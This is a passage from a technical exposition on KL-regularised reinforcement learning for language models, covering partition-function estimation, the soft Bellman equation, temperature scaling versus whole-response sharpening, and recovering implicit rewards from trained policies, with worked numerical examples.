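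| 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.9996 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 0.7 |

At β = 0.1, a perfectly trained model would nearly always solve a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, but would usually fail on one that the reference model solves once in a million. Dymetman suggests choosing s instead of β, estimating p from a batch of reference responses, and computing β from the two. This makes experiments on different models easier to compare, but it requires a good estimate of p, which is hard to get when passes are rare. The formulas also depend on the checker's scale. If it returns −1 and 1, the rewards differ by 2, and exp(2/β) replaces exp(1/β) in the odds formula.

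As β goes to zero, s goes to 1 and π* approaches the reference policy restricted to passing responses, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. A program can sample from it by drawing from the reference policy until a response passes, which takes 1/p draws on average. The filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of all policies whose responses always pass.

At any positive β, π* is a mixture. With probability s it draws from the filtered model, and with probability 1 − s it draws from the reference policy conditioned on failing. β affects only s. Dymetman points out that KL(filtered‖π*) is −log s, which goes to zero as β does, while KL(π*‖filtered) is infinite at every positive β, because π* sometimes fails and the filtered model never does. A language model also gives some probability to failures, so ordinary RLHF, which minimises a reverse KL, can't use the filtered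 model as its target directly. Developers can only lower β, and a trained network may then lose much of the variety that the filtered model keeps, as a later section explains.

### What a sample of responses misses

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so the natural way to estimate it is to draw some responses and average their weights. Take a hard problem with p = 0.001, and set β = 0.1. A pass has a weight of exp(10), or about 22,026, and a failure has a weight of 1. The true Z is 0.999 + 22.026, or about 23.0. With 100 draws, the possible outcomes are:

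| Passes in 100 draws | Probability | Estimate of Z | Estimate of log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 221 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 442 | 6.09 |

The true log Z is 3.14, and no possible sample of this size gives an estimate near it. The estimate of Z is correct on average because the rare huge values balance the many values equal to 1. Taking the logarithm shrinks the huge values, so the estimate of log Z averages only about 0.52. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) pairs this estimator, which is too low on average, with a second one that is too high on average once the sample is large enough. Both use the same draws, so both return zero when every draw fails.

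It takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass, and about 91,000 to bring the typical error in Z down to 10%. For rewards between 0 and 1, the worst possible reward distribution requires about 140 draws to reach the same 10% error at β = 0.5, about 550,000 at β = 0.1, and about 12 billion at β = 0.05. These numbers don't depend on the length of the responses. Sampling replaces a sum that grows exponentially with response length with an average that needs exponentially more draws as 1/β grows, so it works well when β is large and poorly at the small values that developers often choose.

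### Training without knowing Z

Standard reinforcement learning does not require computing Z, because β log Z is a constant in the objective and disappears from the gradient. It can estimate the gradient from responses drawn from the current policy, their rewards and their log-ratios.

Ignoring Z in this way requires generating new responses as the model changes. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that with fresh responses for every update, generation took 0.0512 of the 0.0569 milliseconds that training spent per token. Generating larger batches and using each for 16 updates reduced the total to 0.0126 milliseconds. But the later updates then use responses from an older policy, so the simple argument for ignoring Z no longer applies. Subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt from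 every reward makes no difference on average when the responses come from the current policy, but the choice of number can change the result of training when they come from another policy. In a small simulation by Tang and colleagues that used responses from the reference policy, a standard policy gradient with a KL penalty didn't converge to π*.

One remedy compares two responses to the same prompt, because Z cancels from their ratio. Rearranging the previous section's formula for that ratio gives

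r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β { log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] }

In the running example, the right-hand side for C and B is 0.5 × (2.336 − 0.336) = 1.0, which is their true difference in reward. A method can fit a policy to differences in known rewards this way, without estimating the partition function. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), covered in a later section, does the same with human choices in place of rewards.

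The equation needs at least two scored responses per prompt, and many datasets have only one. It also doesn't capture whether one prompt is harder than another, because that information was in Z. And it doesn't make successes more common. When the pass rate p is 0.001, only about one pair in 500 contains a pass and a failure. The other pairs nearly always contain two failures, and train the policy only to keep their relative probabilities as they were.

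With more than two responses, a method can use all of them at once. Tang and colleagues start from the fact that

r(x,y) − β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

has the same value for every response y, namely β log Z(x). In the running example it is 0.832 for A, B and C alike. Their algorithm, AGRO, computes this quantity with the current policy in place of π*, and changes the policy to reduce its variance within a group of responses to one prompt. Each response is compared with the average of the others. They prove that π* is the only policy with zero variance, wherever the responses come from, as long as every response that the reference policy might write has some chance of appearing.

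The method uses the group average in place of β log Z. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the log-ratios are zero and the average is the mean reward. In the hard problem above, this is about 0.001, while β log Z is 0.314. As the policy improves, the log-ratios correct the average, and at the optimum it equals β log Z exactly. The method avoids averaging weights as large as 22,026, but it still can't learn about passing responses that are missing from the group.

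### Replacing log Z with the mean reward

Some large training runs substitute the mean reward for β log Z throughout training. They use policy mirror descent, in which each round takes the current policy as its reference, draws a batch of responses, and fits the new policy's log-ratios by least squares. The exact target for a response's log-ratio is r/β − log Z. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 replaced β log Z with the batch's mean reward, which makes the target (r − mean reward)/β.

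The hard problem shows why estimating Z from the batch is risky. Suppose one response in a batch of 100 passes, and the program estimates Z for each response from the other 99, as in the analysis by Xu and colleagues. The correct log-ratio for a failure is −3.14, but the estimate gives −5.41. For the single pass, the other 99 responses are all failures, so the estimated log Z is zero and the target is 10. Reaching that target would make the pass 22,026 times as likely. The correct factor is about 957, and anything above 1,000 is impossible because passes have a total probability of 0.001. Using the mean reward instead also gives the pass a target of 10, but the target for each failure is only −0.10, so the update lowers the probability of failures much less strongly. Xu and colleagues find that the error from estimating Z becomes manageable when the number of responses per prompt exceeds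 roughly 1/p, which here is 1,000.

The mean reward brings an error of its own, which doesn't go away with more data. Because β log Z is never below the mean reward, the weights in the substitute target sum to more than one. In the hard problem they sum to about 22.8. No policy can match them, and the regression settles for a compromise. With u for the ratio of the new policy to the old one, Xu and colleagues show that the compromise satisfies

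log u(y) + c·u(y) = [r(y) − mean reward]/β

where the positive constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The exact solution has a constant, log Z, in place of the mean and no c·u term. They then prove that the compromise is the exact optimum of a different objective, with a chi-squared penalty added to the KL penalty. The strength of this second penalty depends on the rewards in the batch. For pass/fail rewards it doesn't vanish as β goes to zero, so the method still resists large changes when the nominal penalty is tiny.

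For p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, solving the equation gives c ≈ 0.074. One round with unlimited data then raises the success rate from 0.1% to about 7.6%, whereas the exact update would raise it to 95.7%. At the exact π*, the added chi-squared penalty would be about 3.4, more than three times the largest possible reward.

This matters to anyone who wants to infer a reward from the finished policy. In the example, a pass becomes about 76 times as likely and a failure about 0.92 times as likely. Multiplying the difference in log-ratios by β gives a reward gap of 0.44, but the true gap is 1. This discrepancy doesn't come from poor optimisation or too little data, and describing the method as "KL-regularised" would not reveal it.

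The substitution works well as a training method. Xu and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with 16 responses per prompt, and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 19.6% with the mean-reward method, 13.8% with GRPO using equally old responses, and 18.5% with a policy gradient using fresh ones. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 44.0% with the mean-reward method and 32.2% with GRPO, although GSPO, a newer variant of GRPO, reached the same level as the mean-reward method. Training with an estimated Z was highly unstable and could collapse, even at much larger values of β. This is good evidence against estimating Z from 16 responses, but it doesn't show that π* is a bad target, since no run had an accurate Z.

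### Learning log Z with a second network

A network that predicts log Z from the prompt can pool what it learns across many prompts. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, designed such a method, called DRO, for data with one scored response per prompt, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. It trains the policy π and a value network V together to minimise the average of

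½ { r(x,y) − V(x) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] }²

The only solution with zero loss everywhere is π = π* and V = β log Z. Zero loss requires π to equal π_ref exp(r/β) divided by exp(V/β), and since probabilities sum to one, exp(V/β) must be Z. Training therefore needs no separate constraint to link V to the policy.

The theorem assumes that the data cover every response the reference policy could write, but a real dataset may have only one response per prompt. In that case, a value network V flexible enough to memorise each prompt's reward would bring the training loss to zero with the policy still equal to the reference. The method relies on V being unable to memorise the rewards, so that it has to predict from the prompt what a typical response would earn.

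Errors in V also carry over to the policy. Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in log π by

(2/β) × max over y of |error in V| × |1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x)|

where μ is the policy that wrote the data. Dividing by β makes errors costlier when β is small. The last factor is zero when μ = π, which agrees with the earlier point that fresh responses make Z irrelevant.

KTO, an earlier method for the same kind of data, assumes one Z for all the prompts in a batch. At β = 0.1, log Z is 3.14 for a prompt with p = 0.001 and 9.31 for one with p = 0.5. A shared value halfway between them would make every log-ratio target for both prompts wrong by about 3.1, or a factor of 22 in probability. Richemond and colleagues found that DRO significantly outperformed KTO in tests on a public set of scored responses, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. FlowRL, a 2025 method for training reasoning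 models, also minimizes a squared error with a learned log Z, using a loss from research on generative flow networks.

It is also possible to learn log Z without learning the policy at the same time. Sander, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Learning of Energy-based Models and their Partition Function*, use a loss that, for a known reward, comes down to finding the number t that minimises

t + E[exp(r/β − t)] − 1

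where the average is over responses from the reference policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(t) = Z, so the minimum is at t = log Z, and the minimum value is log Z too. Any other t gives a larger value, so the expression is always an upper bound. Because no logarithm is applied to the average, a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the loss and of its gradient, however small the sample is. This removes the bias that kept the mean estimate of log Z at 0.52 in the hard problem.

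Learning log Z doesn't remove the noise. Near the correct t, a pass in the hard problem contributes about 957 to the average, while a failure contributes about 0.04. If all the draws for a prompt fail, the best t for that prompt alone is zero. But a network trained on a thousand similar prompts, with 100 draws each, has about a hundred passes to learn from and can predict a sensible value for all the prompts. Sander and colleagues tested the method on assigning sets of labels and on ranking, where their learned log Z also worked on new inputs. They used a uniform reference distribution and no language models, so it is still unknown how well the method works with weights as uneven as those in RLHF.

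### Changing the reward, or bounding the sum

A developer who can choose the reward can choose one with a known Z. Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), introduced in 2025, replaces each raw score with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. A response that scores higher than 80% of them gets a reward of 0.8. If no two responses tie, these rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, whatever the original scores looked like. Averaging exp(r/β) over that range gives

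Z = β [exp(1/β) − 1]

for every prompt. At β = 0.1 this is about 2,203.

A program still has to estimate each response's rank, but the error is much smaller. With 100 reference responses, the typical error in a rank is at most 0.05, which becomes 0.5 in the log-ratio at β = 0.1. The larger problem is that the objective has changed. The best response in a hundred gets about the same reward whether it is far better than the rest or barely better, and we can recover only ranks from a policy trained this way, not the original scores. The formula also fails for pass/fail rewards, because nearly all the responses tie. If a reference response passes with probability p = 0.001 and each response's rank is the share of responses scoring no higher, failures get 0.999 and passes get 1, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 raises the odds of passing by only 1%.

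Someone who needs Z for the original reward, perhaps to measure how far a trained policy is from π*, can try to bound log Z from both sides. The average estimate of log Z from reference samples is a lower bound. Replacing one of the reference responses with an exact sample from π* and averaging the logarithm in the same way gives an upper bound. In the hard problem with 100 responses, the two averages are about 0.52 and 5.25, and the true value is 3.14. The wide gap indicates that the sample is too small, which the lower estimate alone would not show. However, exact samples from π* take a lot of compute. Rejection sampling can supply them when rewards are pass/fail, but at p = 0.001 each one takes about a thousand draws.

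Zhao and colleagues narrowed such bounds in 2024 with twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Their method samples many responses in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones and dropping the others, so that more of the sample ends up where the weights are large. It scores each unfinished response with a learned "twist" function. Ideally, the twist equals the partition function for the rest of the response, which is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might finish it.

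## From whole responses to single tokens

A language model picks each token before the rest of the response exists, so to follow π* it needs the right probability for every possible next token given the text so far. These probabilities follow from π* by the chain rule. Calculating them depends on the partition function for the rest of the response, which is what an ideal twist function would return.

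### The soft value of an unfinished response

Let s be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and let s′ be s with the next token a appended. We assume that the reward for a response is the sum of its token rewards r(s,a). This loses no generality, because a developer who scores only finished responses can assign the whole reward to the last token and zero to the others.

The soft value V(s) is β times the logarithm of the partition function for the rest of the response, counting only the reward still to come. V is zero for a finished response and β log Z(x) for a prompt with no response tokens yet.

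The probability that a response from π* begins with s is the total weight of all responses that begin with s, divided by Z(x). Dividing the probability for s′ by the probability for s gives the probability of the next token. Any reward earned before s appears in both and cancels, which leaves

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp{ [r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)] / β }

The first two terms in the square bracket make up the token's score, which is its immediate reward plus the soft value of the text it leads to:

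q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

Since the next-token probabilities must sum to one, V(s) has to be

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/β)

These two lines together form the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation of reinforcement learning sets the value of a situation to the highest available sum of immediate reward and next value. The soft version replaces that maximum with a weighted average of exponentials, which approaches the maximum as β goes to zero.

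Haarnoja and colleagues used the equation for simulated robots, where an action can have uncertain results and a task can go on forever, so they had to update their estimates of V repeatedly until the estimates converged. With language models, adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, no text recurs, and every response ends, so one pass backwards from the finished responses gives the exact solution. Blondel and colleagues derive the equation from the chain rule alone, without assuming anything about reinforcement learning.

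### A tree with two tokens

Suppose a response consists of a first token, a or b, and a second token, c or d. The reference policy gives each option probability ½, and β = 1. The response "ac" receives a reward of 2 at its last token, and the other three responses receive 0.

Working backwards, the soft value after a is log(½e² + ½) = 1.434. After b it is 0, because neither continuation earns anything. At the start it is log(½e^1.434 + ½) = 0.954, which is also log Z. These three numbers determine every next-token probability:

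| Token | Own reward | π_ref | π* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.479 |
| b, first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.193 | −0.954 |
| c, after a | 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.566 |
| d, after a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.119 | −1.434 |
| c or d, after b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The product 0.807 × 0.881 is 0.711, which matches the probability of "ac" from the whole-response formula, ¼e²/2.597.

Blondel and colleagues show that the derivative of the soft value at the start with respect to a token's reward is the probability that π* writes the text up to and including that token. Here, adding 0.01 to the reward of the first token a would raise the starting value by about 0.008.

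### Converting in both directions

The mapping from r to q has an inverse, which subtracts the next soft value instead of adding it:

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(s′)

For the token that ends a response there is no next value, and r equals q. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two formulas give a one-to-one correspondence between token rewards, which define an energy-based model, and token scores, which define an ordinary language model. (They present it without a reference policy first and add one in an appendix.)

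Finding r from q takes far less computation than finding q from r. Finding r along one response takes one sum over the vocabulary at each position. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 5 million terms, and the model already computes these sums when it turns scores into probabilities. Finding q from r requires soft values, each of which depends on every possible continuation, so the computation grows exponentially with length. Blondel and colleagues describe KL-penalised training as distilling the energy-based model into an ordinary one, so that a network learns to approximate q without the exact calculation.

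The inverse mapping takes little compute, but the rewards it returns are partly arbitrary. A softmax ignores any constant added to all the token scores in one context, so a real model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each context, which the inverse mapping passes on to r. In the example, we could use the log-ratios in the table as the scores. Every soft value would then be zero, and the inverse mapping would return a "reward" of 0.479 for the first token a. These rewards produce exactly the same policy as the original ones. The next section explains which token rewards the policy determines.

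Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) remark in *From r to Q* that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Q-function is the standard name for a score like q. This is true even of a network with random weights, so it provides no evidence about how the model was trained.

### Can a next-token model look ahead?

The token a has zero reward, but π* assigns it probability 0.807 because of what can follow. A model that outputs this probability at the first step therefore accounts for the second step. Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token models inherently have the ability to look ahead, provided they learn q appropriately.

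The correspondence holds in function space, which means that the model can be any function, as if it stored a separate score for every token in every possible context. It shows that writing from left to right does not by itself prevent a model from representing a distribution that depends on the whole text. However, a network of a given size may be unable to compute the soft values, and training may not find them.

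For imperfect scores, Blondel and colleagues prove a bound:

KL(π*‖π) ≤ 2T max |q* − q|

Here T is the maximum length, q* denotes the exact scores, q denotes the model's scores, and β = 1 (other values require dividing the scores by β first). The proof adds up the divergences at each token. An error of ε in the scores can change a token's log-probability by at most 2ε, with one ε from the score itself and one from the normalising sum. The proof also works with π and π* exchanged, so the same bound applies to KL(π‖π*), which determines how far the policy falls short of the best penalised reward.

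If every score is within 0.1 of its exact value and responses have up to 100 tokens, the bound is 20, which would allow the two distributions to be almost unrelated. For small errors, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives a tighter bound of Tε²/2, which is 0.5 here. Both bounds depend on the largest error in any context, however rare, which nobody can measure for a real model. Blondel and colleagues also cite a theorem that a transformer can approximate q* to within any chosen error, but the construction needs internal vectors whose size grows with the vocabulary.

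Their experiment used sequences short enough to list in full. One setting had 4 tokens from a vocabulary of 8 (4,096 sequences), and another had 8 tokens from a vocabulary of 4 (65,536 sequences). They trained one small transformer to score whole sequences and another to predict each token from the earlier ones, with about 3,600 or 77,000 parameters. Both kinds of model converged to the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. When the data followed a Zipf distribution, which has a long tail of rarer sequences, the next-token model's scores also approached those the mapping predicts. When nearly all the probability was on a single sequence, the distributions converged but the scores could remain far apart, because large differences in score hardly matter for continuations that almost never occur.

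This experiment is a good check of the algebra. But the researchers computed the loss exactly over every sequence at each training step, and they fitted the models to a known distribution instead of training them on rewards. A developer training a large model sees a tiny fraction of the possible responses and has to discover which ones score well. So the experiment doesn't measure how closely ordinary training approximates soft values over hundreds of tokens.

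A dispute about planning involves the same gap. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is structurally short-sighted, because at each position the model receives the correct earlier tokens and has to predict only the next one. Blondel and colleagues reply that this training has the same optimum in function space as fitting an energy-based model to the data, so any failure must come from optimisation or the limits of the network. They are right about the objective, but anyone deciding whether to trust a trained model's look-ahead needs to know how the model actually behaves, including any failures caused by optimisation.

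Computation also sets a limit that better optimisation can't remove. Take the previous section's logic puzzle, with n random bits and β below 1/n, and suppose it has exactly one solution. If the puzzle is long, π* nearly always starts with the correct first bit. A model with the exact next-token probabilities could solve the puzzle by choosing the likelier bit at each of the n steps. Probably no fast method can solve every such puzzle, and if so, a network that does a modest amount of work per token can't have the right probabilities for all of them. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves results of this kind. The limits hold however much data and computation go into training, unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the sequence length.

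A model that writes out its reasoning does more computation before it answers, which may relax the limit in practice. Blondel and colleagues say that how such reasoning affects what these models can express is an open question.

### A token's log-ratio is an advantage

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π*(a|s) and multiplying by β gives

β log[ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

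Rafailov and colleagues derive this equation to interpret models trained with DPO, but it holds for π* however a developer reaches it. The right-hand side is the token's immediate reward plus the change in soft value. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a quantity an advantage, because it measures how much better an action is than the situation it starts from. (Rafailov and colleagues include the reference policy's log-probability in their Q. With that convention, Q − V is β log π*, and the log-ratio is what remains after subtracting β log π_ref.)

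In the tree, the first token a has no reward of its own. Its log-ratio is 0.479 because writing it raises the soft value from 0.954 to 1.434. The token c then collects the full reward of 2, but its log-ratio is only 0.566, because the soft value of 1.434 had already anticipated most of that reward. Over the whole response the intermediate value cancels:

0.479 + 0.566 = 1.045 = 2 − 0.954

This is r − β log Z, as the formula for whole responses requires.

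A token's log-ratio can differ from its reward. The log-ratios of a and c are almost equal, but the reward arrives only with c. The log-ratio of d is −1.434 after a and 0 after b, although d's reward is zero in both places. The value after a is negative because choosing d there forfeits a good chance of a reward, while after b there is no reward to forfeit.

The split also depends on the reference policy's probabilities. Suppose the reference policy writes c after a 99% of the time instead of half the time. The soft value after a is then 1.991, the log-ratio of c falls to 0.009, and the log-ratio of a rises to 0.565. The reward still comes entirely from c, but almost none of it appears in c's log-ratio. A token that completes a correct answer can therefore have a log-ratio near zero because the reference policy was already very likely to write it.

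When the only reward comes at the end of the response, β times the sum of the log-ratios up to a point s equals V(s) − V(x), the change in soft value since the prompt x. This running total measures how the response's prospects have changed, and it is easier to interpret than any single token's log-ratio. A later section covers experiments that use it to score reasoning steps.

The average log-ratio depends on which policy generated the text. Rafailov and colleagues show that β times the log-ratio, averaged over tokens drawn from the reference policy, is −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. At the first token of the tree, this average is (0.479 − 0.954)/2, or about −0.24. Averaged over tokens drawn from π*, it is about +0.20. Mildly negative log-ratios are therefore normal in text from the reference model and don't indicate a problem.

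Rafailov and colleagues also examined token log-ratios in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they trained with DPO on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary offer to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The tokens with the errors stood out in their log-ratios, while the other tokens kept similar values. The result is encouraging because the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries, but it comes from a few examples, and the researchers themselves call it qualitative. It also can't separate a token's own reward from a change in prospects, since both affect the log-ratio in the same way.

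The equation is also useful for search. Suppose a program searches for the several-token extension of a response with the highest total of reward, β log π_ref and the soft value at the end. Summing the equation over those tokens shows that this total equals β log π* of the extension plus V(s), the soft value before it. Since V(s) is the same for every candidate, the program can rank the candidates by their probability under π*, without a separate value model. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. With five beams, their models' summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than with one beam, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and their quality fell, which suggests that the search was exploiting flaws in what the model had learned.

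### Why a lower temperature does not sharpen whole responses

People who want more predictable text from a model usually lower its sampling temperature. At temperature τ, the program raises each next-token probability to the power α = 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. This does not generally raise the probability of each whole response to the power α. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the assumption that it does a common misconception, and Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, had already described the token-by-token method as myopic.

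A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model starts with a 40% of the time and always continues with c. It starts with b the other 60% of the time and continues with d, e or f, each equally likely. The most probable response is "ac", at 0.4, and the other three have probability 0.2 each. With α = 2:

| | First token a | First token b | Probability of "ac" |
|---|---|---|---|
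| Original model | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Temperature 0.5, token by token | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| Whole responses squared | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.571 |

Lowering the temperature token by token has made the most probable response less likely. This method compares 0.4² with 0.6², so b gains. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses compares 0.4² with 3 × 0.2², so a gains, because b's probability is split among three responses and squaring shrinks smaller probabilities proportionally more.

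The soft Bellman equation identifies what the token-by-token method leaves out. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that raising whole-response probabilities to the power α gives the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective when the model itself is the reference and the reward is log π_ref(y|x), with α = 1 + 1/β. In this case α = 2 corresponds to β = 1. Each token's own reward is then its log-probability, and the soft value after it is the logarithm of

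Σ π_ref(rest | text so far)^α

where the sum is over all continuations. This sum is 1 after a and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 after b. The correct weights for the first token are therefore 0.16 × 1 and 0.36 × 1/3, which gives the probabilities 0.571 and 0.429. Lowering the temperature keeps the immediate reward and drops the soft value. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove the same decomposition and note that the two methods agree at the last token, where nothing remains to be written. At earlier positions they agree only if the sum is the same for every possible next token, as *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) points out. That would happen if each token were independent of the ones before it, but it isn't true of language in general.

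Tomihari and Sato measure the gap with the Rényi entropy of the continuations, a generalisation of ordinary entropy. Sharpening whole responses favours tokens with more predictable continuations more than lowering the temperature does. In the example, it triples the odds of a over b.

Lowering the temperature of each token can even make the whole response more varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives an example with two binary tokens. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, whereas after a 0 it is 99% certain. The entropy of the whole response falls from 1.074 at temperature 1 to 1.053 at temperature 0.5. It then rises to 1.077 at temperature 0.1, because the first token is 1 more often and the second is still almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses,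 by contrast, never raises its entropy.

Sampling from the properly sharpened distribution takes extra computation because each step needs information about the continuations. Karan and Du start with a draft, pick a random position, rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that uses only ratios of probabilities, so the partition function cancels. Repeating this enough times produces samples from the sharpened distribution. With three small open models and no training, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark and beat it on a coding benchmark. According to Ji and colleagues, it used about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on the mathematics problems. Their own method estimates the missing sum for a few candidate tokens by sampling possible continuations, and reduced the delay more than tenfold. *Power-SMC*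 (2026) samples tokens from a distribution that is easy to sample from and corrects with a weight at each step.

Tomihari and Sato instead train a model on samples from the sharpened distribution, which moves the extra computation from use to training. They also show that sharpening improves the true reward only when that reward and the model's log-probability are positively correlated under the sharpened distribution. If the model's most probable answers are wrong, sharpening makes it worse.

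For a model trained on a reward, sharpening whole responses also differs from training with a smaller β. Raising π* to the power α gives weights of π_ref(y|x)^α exp(αr/β), so it sharpens the reference policy's distribution along with the effect of the reward. The two methods give the same result only when the reference policy gives every response the same probability, as in the tree with rewards for "ac".

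Even in that tree, changing the temperature token by token distorts the policy's implied rewards. Under π*, "ad" and "bc" both have a reward of 0 and are equally likely. At temperature 0.5, "ad" has a probability of 0.017 and "bc" has 0.027. Log-ratios computed from these probabilities with β = 1 would make the reward for "ad" appear 0.46 lower than the reward for "bc". Anyone inferring rewards from a model should therefore use its probabilities at temperature 1, even if the text was sampled at a lower temperature.

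## Recovering a reward from a policy and what stays undetermined

Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, and anyone who can run both models can compute it. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt. If training reached π* exactly, which the next section examines, the implicit reward differs from the true one only by a constant for each prompt. (Rafailov and colleagues print the last term as −Z(x). Rearranging the formula gives +β log Z(x), which is the version to use.)

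### The procedure

To compute the implicit reward of a response:

1. Run the trained model on the prompt followed by the response, and record the log-probability of each response token, including the token that ends the response.
2. Run the reference model on exactly the same tokens and record its log-probabilities.
3. Add up each list, and subtract the reference model's total from the trained model's.
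4. Multiply the difference by β.

The results are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. The two models only score responses, so each response takes one pass through each model and can come from a person or a third model. The log-probabilities should be computed over the full vocabulary at temperature 1, because sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens change the distribution. Both models also need the same tokenizer and the same formatting around the prompt. Small numerical errors can add up. A consistent error of 0.001 per token changes the log-ratio of a 1,000-token response by 1.

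In the running example, with β = 0.5:

| Response | log π* | log π_ref | Log-ratio | Implicit reward | Adding 0.832 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.02 | −0.36 | −1.66 | −0.832 | 0 |
| B | −1.05 | −1.39 | 0.34 | 0.168 | 1 |
| C | −0.66 | −3.00 | 2.34 | 1.168 | 2 |

An outside analyst can fill in every column except the last, which requires Z. The analyst can still work out from the implicit rewards alone that B's reward is 1 higher than A's and C's is 1 higher than B's.

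### A missing constant for every prompt

The earlier methods for estimating Z don't help here because they average exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, and r is unknown. Substituting the implicit reward (the log-ratio scaled by β) for r always gives Z = 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy and predict the same preferences. The implicit reward is the only member of its equivalence class whose partition function is 1.

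Suppose every response to some prompt has a reward of 5. The target policy then equals the reference policy, so every log-ratio is 0. The log-ratios would also be 0 if every reward were −5. An analyst who compared implicit rewards across prompts would rank the responses with a reward of 5 below B, which has an implicit reward of 0.168 but a true reward of 1.

Pass/fail rewards have the same issue. If the reference model solves one problem once in a thousand attempts and another half the time, then at β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.314 for the hard problem and 0.931 for the easy one. A correct answer to either has a reward of 1, but its implicit reward is 0.686 on the hard problem and 0.069 on the easy one. Sorting correct answers to many problems by implicit reward would therefore sort them by how often the reference model solves each problem.

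An analyst who knows the true reward of one response to a prompt can work out that prompt's constant. For instance, if the developers always gave an empty answer a reward of 0, the analyst could subtract the empty answer's implicit reward from those of the other responses to the same prompt.

### Scale, reference and unseen responses

The policy determines only the ratio r/β, so if β is unknown, the scale of the reward is too. In the example, the reward gap between neighbouring responses is 0.2 if β = 0.1 and 10 if β = 5. In both cases the responses keep the same order, and C is as far above B as B is above A.

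A published β may be misleading if the developers reset the reference model during training, since two rounds at the same β amount to one round at β/2. An analyst who uses the published β and the original reference model would then find reward gaps twice as large as the true ones. Using the model from the end of the first round as the reference would give the right gaps.

A mistake about the reference is worse because it can change the order. If the analyst substitutes another policy ρ for π_ref, the procedure returns, up to a constant,

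r(x,y) + β log[ π_ref(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Dropping the reference means treating ρ as constant, which adds β log π_ref(y|x) to the recovered reward. This inflates the reward of responses that were already likely before training, relative to less likely ones. In the example, the gap between B and C shrinks from 1 to about 0.195, and the gap between A and B shrinks to about 0.485. At β = 1, π* gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211, so ranking them by log π* alone reverses the true order.

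Developers don't always release the checkpoint they used as the reference. If an analyst uses the original pretrained model instead, the log-ratio also reflects any training done between pretraining and the start of reinforcement learning.

Some researchers deliberately leave out the reference policy. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an "endogenous reward" derived from the outputs of a model trained only to predict the next token. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by an expert. This assumption is hard to accept for internet text, where a popular misconception can appear more often than the correct statement and so get a higher log-probability.

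*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) examines a more plausible case, a specialist model fine-tuned on high-quality text in one field. Even there, using the specialist's log-probability as a reward favours trivial text, because the most predictable continuation always scores highest. The paper proposes correcting this by comparing the specialist with a generalist model, which reintroduces a kind of reference.

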